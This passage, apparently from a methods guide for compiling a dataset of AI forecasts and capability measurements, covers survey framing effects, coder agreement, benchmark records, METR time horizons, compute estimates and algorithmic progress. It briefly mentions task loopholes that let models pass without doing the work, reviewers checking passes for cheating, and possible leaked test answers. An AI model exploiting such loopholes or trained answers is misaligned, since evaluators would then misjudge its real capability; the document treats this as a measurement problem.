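Even with a fixed definition, the form of the question affects the forecasts. The 2023 survey randomly gave half its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. It gave the other half three dates and asked for the probability by each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years.

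The raw answers show the same pattern as those figures, which come from fitted curves. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Respondents were split in half at random, so a difference of opinion between the two groups is an unlikely explanation. In the 2019 survey, timelines were also shorter, by 57%, when the question asked for years. Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight.

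A third approach was to ask researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 years, close to the combined HLMI forecast of 24 years and far below the 93 years for full automation.

People who volunteer a prediction usually name a year, while a tournament question usually fixes the date and asks for a probability, so some of the difference between public statements and tournament forecasts could come from the form of the answer. Changes over time are safer to interpret if the form stays the same. The 13-year shift in HLMI forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys looks like a real change of opinion, because even the half of the 2023 sample with later forecasts gave 34 years, which is shorter than the 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

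Some surveys asked for a prediction without a probability. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists three of these and says it is unclear whether the answers mean the same as a 50% date. The probability field for these records should stay empty.

For survey answers, the dataset should also record the numbers people entered. The published 50% years come from fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. Because each curve has only two adjustable parameters, it can't always match all three answers. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The fitting makes little difference to the average over hundreds of people, but it misstates what that respondent believed.

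### A second coder

Armstrong published a second copy of his data without his estimates and invited others to produce theirs. He asked them to choose their criteria in advance and to report their results whether or not they agreed with his. This covers most of double coding, in which two people separately code the same predictions using the same written rules, and the compiler measures how often they agree before resolving the disagreements. AI Impacts' two dates are a useful second reading of the collection, but they don't measure agreement between coders because AI Impacts used different rules.

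Simple percentage agreement is too generous, since two coders will agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 "within" statements into ranges and end dates. They agree that 55 are end dates and 25 are ranges, so observed agreement is 80%. The first coder chose "end date" 70 times and the second 60 times. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both choose "end date" 42% of the time and "range" 12% of the time, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A result like this suggests that the rule for "within" is too vague, and the coders should rewrite it and try again on new statements.

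Kappa suits categories such as the speaker's field or the type of target. It is a poor measure of agreement on years because its basic form treats a one-year disagreement the same as a hundred-year one. For dates, it is easier to interpret the median gap between the coders and the share of records on which they differ by more than five years.

Coders should also work without the speaker's name where they can. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this for judging non-experts' predictions. Where hiding the name is impossible, they suggest asking whether the prediction would seem more convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. Hiding the name won't always work, since the passage a coder needs for context often reveals the author. High agreement between coders shows only that the rules are clear. Two coders who apply the midpoint rule to McCarthy's prediction will both get 2229,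 even if that date misrepresents what he meant.

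## Recording past progress in AI capabilities

Checking a coded prediction requires a dated measurement of what AI systems could do, usually with details of how they were tested. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests reasoning in small game-like environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up.

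A table listing only each model's best score would put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, even though Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher when both used the standard set-up. A prediction that GPT-6.2 Astra would reach 80% came true on one set-up but not the other.

### What to record with each score

A compiler should record the model's release date, the tools it could use and who ran the test, in addition to the fields that Costa lists, such as the test version, prompting and computing allowed. Epoch AI's data provide an example of such a record. In one row, the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini scores 19% on the private part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in its 28 February 2025 version. The row also lists the model's effort setting, which controls how much computing it uses before it answers, as medium.

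A model's measured performance also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, describes switching from the group's own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the same tasks, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Chance probably explains some of this, but when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did significantly better with the old software.

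Each record needs the model's release date, which helps establish when a capability existed, and the result's publication date, which shows when a forecaster could have known about it. These dates can be far apart, as METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to test a model and sometimes publishes much later.

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with the same documented settings for every model, and takes other results from official leaderboards or primary sources. Developers who test their own models may know best how to get good results from them, but they also choose which results to publish.

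### Why a single test gives a short series

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. On ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Progress is also hard to measure on tests where every model scores under 1%, because a real improvement may not show up at all.

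Flawed questions lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong on 4 questions out of 100, a perfect model scores 96%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the key. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed 53 because of faults it had found. Most of these had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

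Leaked answers are harder to detect. In a post on how its modelling choices affect its results, METR (2026) recalculated time horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of public research-engineering tasks of a kind the model is especially good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate. A gap between public and private scores is therefore a reason to check for leaked answers but doesn't prove a leak, and a compiler should record both scores.

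A series of test results can have gaps because developers can skip tests on which their models do badly, and independent testers don't have time for everything. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group's running list of results, names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warns against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable models. A compiler should mark such models "not tested" so that readers don't mistake the gap for a pause in progress.

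### Joining many tests into one scale

One way to get a longer series is to combine tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores from 41 benchmarks, which Epoch AI links through models that took more than one of them. The method comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness s:

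expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

Here is a small invented example, with a steepness of 1 for both tests and the easy test's difficulty set at 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90% | 20% | 2.2 |
| L | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
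| M | Not taken | 60% | 4.0 |

K's 90% on the easy test gives it a capability of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Its 20% on the hard test gives ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.4, so K is 1.4 below that test's difficulty, which must be 3.6. M's 60% on the hard test puts it 0.4 above that difficulty, at 4.0. L and M can now be compared, even though they never took the same test.

The comparison depends entirely on K. If a retest raises K's score on the hard test to 40%, the test's difficulty drops to 2.6 and M's capability to 3.0, even though nobody has retested M. In the real index, many models link the tests, so one score matters much less. But new results can still change old values, so a compiler who uses the index should save a dated copy.

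The units are also hard to interpret, since nobody can say what ten extra points would let a model do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a trade-off of combining so many benchmarks. A single scale also hides differences between skills, so a model that is excellent at coding but poor at visual puzzles may rank higher or lower depending on which tests it took.

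The index is more useful for studying the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, uses the method to estimate algorithmic progress and detect sudden accelerations. METR estimates that scores on another benchmark measure, Anthropic's AECI, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The scores alone can't show what caused this. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI itself probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence.

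### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces the abstract scale with human working time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
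3. METR fits a curve to the model's results, with longer tasks having a lower chance of success.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, like the one in the Epoch index. For a task that takes people time t,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β is 0.5, the 50% horizon stays at two hours but the 80% horizon falls to 7.5 minutes, so a record must give the success rate along with the length.

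A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The model also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about a third. The people used for comparison are new to the project, so they need longer than someone who knows the code.

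Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which moved the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks.

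Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

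### The January 2026 revision

METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months. The January 2026 revision added 73 tasks, bringing the total to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
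| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The long-run trends in the first row agree partly because both start from the same estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The trend since 2023 changed much more, from about 4.6-fold growth a year to 6.9-fold. Estimated horizons fell for early models and rose for recent ones, which made the line steeper. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

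Such revisions can change whether a prediction is scored as correct. A prediction that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of more than five hours would be wrong under the old estimate of 289 minutes but right under the new one of 320 minutes. It may now count as wrong again, because in March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. A record should therefore keep every published estimate with its date and the version of the task suite.

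### Running out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if its task suite contains both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. By early 2026, the suite had few tasks that the strongest models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. Her colleague David Rein also called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

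The human times add further uncertainty. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Many of the tasks that look longest probably have overestimated times, which pushes up the best models' horizons. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of 60%, or none at all.

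Such errors affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under various assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time. It also does not address the choice of tasks, which made the largest difference in January.

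In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had by then added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

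That is about 110 days, which falls between the January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration. Faisal also says the doubling time in METR's original chart was four months, but it was seven. A compiler should take these figures from METR's own data.

The November update also tested work that computers can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results belong in separate rows, because a time horizon based mainly on software tasks does not cover this kind of work.

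### Real work, output and revenue

Good test results don't guarantee good results at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by models' scores on the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the index scores into time horizons, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. But a gap in this direction is plausible, because METR itself found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when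 a program scored it.

The results of studies of programmers also depend on what researchers count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Since the firm had set a target, some of the increase may reflect smaller or less valuable changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The accuracy of a prediction that AI would double programmers' output could therefore depend on whether output means code or finished software.

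Counts of users need similar care, since weekly users, monthly users and registered accounts are different quantities. Revenue figures depend on how companies count sales. In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, had reached $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that without that adjustment it was about $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by *Fortune*.

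If a compiler entered $70 billion for September and $50 billion for November, the dataset would show revenue falling by 29% in two months, when revenue had hardly changed. Adding up revenue across companies can mislead in a similar way if one company counts partner sales in full and another does not. Each revenue row should therefore include the period, how partner sales were counted and the original source. A correction should get a new row linked to the old one.

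### Which measure suits which prediction

| Prediction | Suitable measure | What to specify |
|---|---|---|
| A model will reach a certain score | The named test | Version, set-up and effort allowed |
| AI will win a contest or prove a theorem | A dated record of the event | Who judges, and how much human help is allowed |
| AI progress will speed up | The Epoch index and time horizons together | Dated copies of both |
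| AI will complete week-long software projects | Time horizon | Success rate and task suite |
| AI will do a particular job | Trials on real work from that job | Who judges the work, and by what standard |
| AI will make programmers more productive | Finished software and its use | What counts as output |
| AI companies will grow quickly | Revenue | Period and treatment of partner sales |

No row in the table is enough to confirm a prediction of human-level AI. If the definition requires machines to do every task better than people, high scores on any set of tests leave other tasks untested. But one well-run test on which people clearly do better is enough to show that AI has not reached that level. METR's evaluation-design task was a strong candidate for such a test in November 2026.

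## Recording past inputs to AI research

A higher test score can come from a larger training run, better methods or better data, and scores alone don't show which of these caused the improvement. The dataset should therefore also record what went into each system. Training compute is the best documented input, although developers of leading models often keep the figure secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

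### Two ways to estimate training compute

A compiler who knows a language model's size and how much text it learned from can count the operations. Size means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

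Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, for a total of six operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

If training goes through the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count.

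The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the guide to its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

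Llama 2-70B has enough published detail to use both methods, and Epoch AI's *Records* shows the calculations. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, only 9% more.

Few models are this well documented. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. Its database records utilisation for only 63 models. Other missing details can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week of training on one chip but didn't give the number format, and the choice of format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

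Epoch AI labels each record by its uncertainty. It thinks there is a 90% chance that a "Confident" value is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" value within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" value within a factor of 31. The top of a Speculative range is therefore almost a thousand times the bottom. GPT-4 is Speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. The label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a Speculative model may still have a reliable compute figure.

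When very little is known about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from its benchmark scores, using models whose compute is known. Anyone studying how compute affects scores has to remove these records, which can be identified from the field for the estimation method. Otherwise, their results will partly reproduce the curve that Epoch AI used to make the estimates.

### What gets into Epoch AI's database

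| Subset | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All | A documented model that learns from data and that somebody actually trained | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one test of importance, such as citations, users, cost or record performance | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | Used, or may have used, at least 10²³ FLOP | 521 |
| Frontier | Among the top five by training compute when released | 138 |

Staff find models through literature reviews, bibliographies, older datasets, news and suggestions, and an automated search for new releases runs every week. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, prominent models usually appear within days, while others can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. In June 2026 the database had only 215 models from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention.

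Most of the models have no compute figure, and only 6% have a training cost. A blank can mean that the developer disclosed too little, or that nobody has done the calculation yet, because Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that staff often add compute estimates later. When Epoch AI knows only the year a model was published, it enters 1 July as the date, so a compiler who matches models to forecasts by month should check for these placeholders.

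Epoch AI's rules for notable models can bias a trend. A model qualifies if its paper has over 5,000 citations, but citations take years to accumulate. If two papers from 2020 and 2024 each gain 1,000 citations a year, only the older one will have passed the threshold by December 2026. A new model can qualify immediately if its training cost reaches $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive run so far, whichever is greater. Cheap models are therefore more likely to be missing from recent years than from earlier ones, which can make compute appear to grow faster than it did. Epoch AI also prefers the largest version when a developer releases several sizes of a model, which further raises the average compute.

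The citation threshold used to be 1,000, according to the older *Epoch Database Guide*. Raising it excludes moderately cited models from every period, so the effect on the trend isn't clear without running the analysis with both thresholds. Epoch AI's *Changelog* had three entries in May 2026, and none mentions the change. In July 2026 Epoch AI's main page for the database still gave the old threshold and defined frontier models as the top ten, while the field guide now uses the top five. Without a complete change log, users have to compare old copies of the documentation to find out which rule applied when.

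### Growth in compute and cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, which roughly accounts for the difference (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2).

The growth rate of compute depends on which models are included. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Over ten years, 5-fold growth multiplies compute by 9.8 million and 4.1-fold growth by 1.3 million. The two rates also cover different periods, so anyone compiling the dataset should record the subset of models, the dates and the database version with each growth rate.

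Part of the growth comes from longer training runs, but runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, frontier models would reach that limit around 2027.

### Money

"Spending on AI" can refer to quantities of very different sizes. Epoch AI's figure for training cost covers only the model's own training, counting energy and a share of the hardware's price, in 2023 dollars. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training data that AI models generate) and other research. A series of training costs therefore omits most of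 the research budget, and it will give the wrong growth rate for that budget if the 10% share changes.

Total computing bills are even larger because they include serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In September 2026 Epoch AI launched a dataset that estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Some of this capacity belongs to partners who run a developer's models in their own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that whether this capacity is counted as the developer's or the partner's can change a developer's total by around 10–25%.

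Investment figures go back further but are less closely related to research. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes an increase in private investment in AI start-ups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. These figures leave out what large companies such as Google spent on their own laboratories, and a start-up may spend the money on sales or keep it for years. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but it also pays for computing unrelated to AI research.

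### Researchers and data

Much less has been recorded about the people doing AI research, and AI Impacts still listed the size of the field as an open question. A compiler can count paper authors, staff profiles on networking sites or job advertisements, but each source measures something different. The Llama 2 paper lists 68 authors, but that count doesn't show how many worked on it full-time. If a company stops publishing, its author count falls to zero even if it is still hiring. Job advertisements, such as the 1,604 Chinese AI postings that Epoch AI studied in 2026, show whom companies want to hire rather than who works there.

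*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate from earlier work by Davidson and colleagues that the number of software researchers grows by 110% a year, so it more than doubles annually. If most of the new researchers are beginners, research effort grows more slowly than their number.

Adjusting for quality is hard because nobody observes a researcher's contribution directly. One option is to divide the payroll by a typical salary, so that someone who earns three times as much counts as three people. In AI, though, salaries partly reflect how hard companies compete for a few well-known researchers. If quality is judged by results instead, the adjusted headcount can't help explain those results. AI Impacts suggests examining a small random sample in detail, which avoids both problems but requires expert judgement and would need repeating for each period.

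A constant-quality count would show how much effort a steady trend takes. For example, Hernandez and Brown quote a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

AI now does some research work, so headcounts miss part of the labour. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the public price, was doubling roughly every month. This value doesn't measure how much human work the agents replaced. Until someone can measure that, a dataset should record agent use as a separate series rather than convert it into an equivalent number of researchers.

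The quantity of training data is simple to measure, but the units vary between fields and periods. The *Epoch Database Guide* counted words for language models, images for image classifiers and time steps for game-playing systems. Switching a series from words to tokens would create a jump, since a token is often only part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year and compute 5-fold. If both rates held for the same dense language models, the formula for counting operations would imply that parameters doubled each year.

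Token counts also don't measure data quality. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text. Spending gives a rough idea of the effort involved. For example, the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. No standard series tracks quality itself, so estimates of algorithmic progress usually include improvements in data.

### Measuring algorithmic progress in image recognition

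Hernandez and Brown came close to measuring algorithmic progress directly, by tracking the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They trained newer image-recognition models until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential model from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

Even this measurement depends on details of the set-up. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Changing how fast the newer models learned often improved their measured efficiency two- to four-fold. The method also can't measure the progress that made AlexNet possible, because earlier systems never reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown therefore think 44-fold is probably an underestimate.

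They found faster progress on other tasks, such as machine translation, where the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites another study of image recognition, which found that the compute requirement halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The estimated rate of progress can therefore depend as much on the method as on the task.

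### Inferring it for language models

Repeating the AlexNet experiment with today's largest language models would cost far too much, so researchers infer progress from models that companies have already released. The simplest method is to pick a score and find, for each date, the least compute any model had needed to reach it. In an invented example, a fall from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 to 10²³ in 2024 would be a 10-fold reduction in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

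This method is unreliable when there are few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by Anson Ho from February 2026, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million-fold in a year (5¹²). Most of the gap between the two models is probably due to differences between the companies rather than a month of progress.

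The other method fits one equation to many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, uses

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k from families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, or about 6 times. Progress therefore reduced the compute requirement about 6-fold a year.

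That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from three families of four models each. Using only the Llama 2 models would give 4-fold a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models would give 20-fold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Another common assumption is that all laboratories have equally good methods on a given date. Ho made this assumption in his 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months. In his 2026 article, he acknowledges Parker Whitfill's objection that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower. Compute and date are also hard to separate because training runs grew steadily while methods improved.

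### How scale, data and task change the rate

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements to test where the gains came from. The 2024 study implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested themselves.

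Much of the gap could come from methods that work better with more compute. The largest such change was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text in sequence, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. In small experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. Extrapolating the trends to the scale of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters.

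If this is right, some of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries comes from one old discovery that helps more as training runs grow. The measured rate of progress then also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which it has a constant 2-fold advantage.

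Because efficiency gains can vary with scale, it is also harder to combine compute and algorithms into one series. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". They called the estimate speculative. The 25-fold gain came from small image models, and the largest systems may have gained more or less.

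Better data may explain much of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argued this mainly from experience. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested it by combining training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives 44-fold, but the paper's joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year implies only about 15-fold over the six years, so the separate gains overlap.

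Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, and expect that coding tests would give very different figures. They also warn that small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered data, and that many improvements in model design were valuable because they made larger training runs possible. Their experiment is good evidence about data at small scale but doesn't establish what drove progress in the largest models.

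The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from studying how little compute developers need to match an existing capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that used the least compute to reach each level of capability. These models may learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency even though it depends on an existing model that took much more compute to train.

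| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation from small experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small language models on easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
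| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score on many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including later stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

These figures shouldn't be averaged because they measure different things. The small-scale experiments have the best controls, but their models are the least like those that most forecasts are about. The higher figures describe recent models more directly, but they rely on uncertain compute estimates and may count distillation as progress. For the largest models, a range of roughly 2- to 50-fold is easier to defend than any single number.

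Falling prices are an even less reliable guide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and smaller models that developers train for longer to make them cheap to run.

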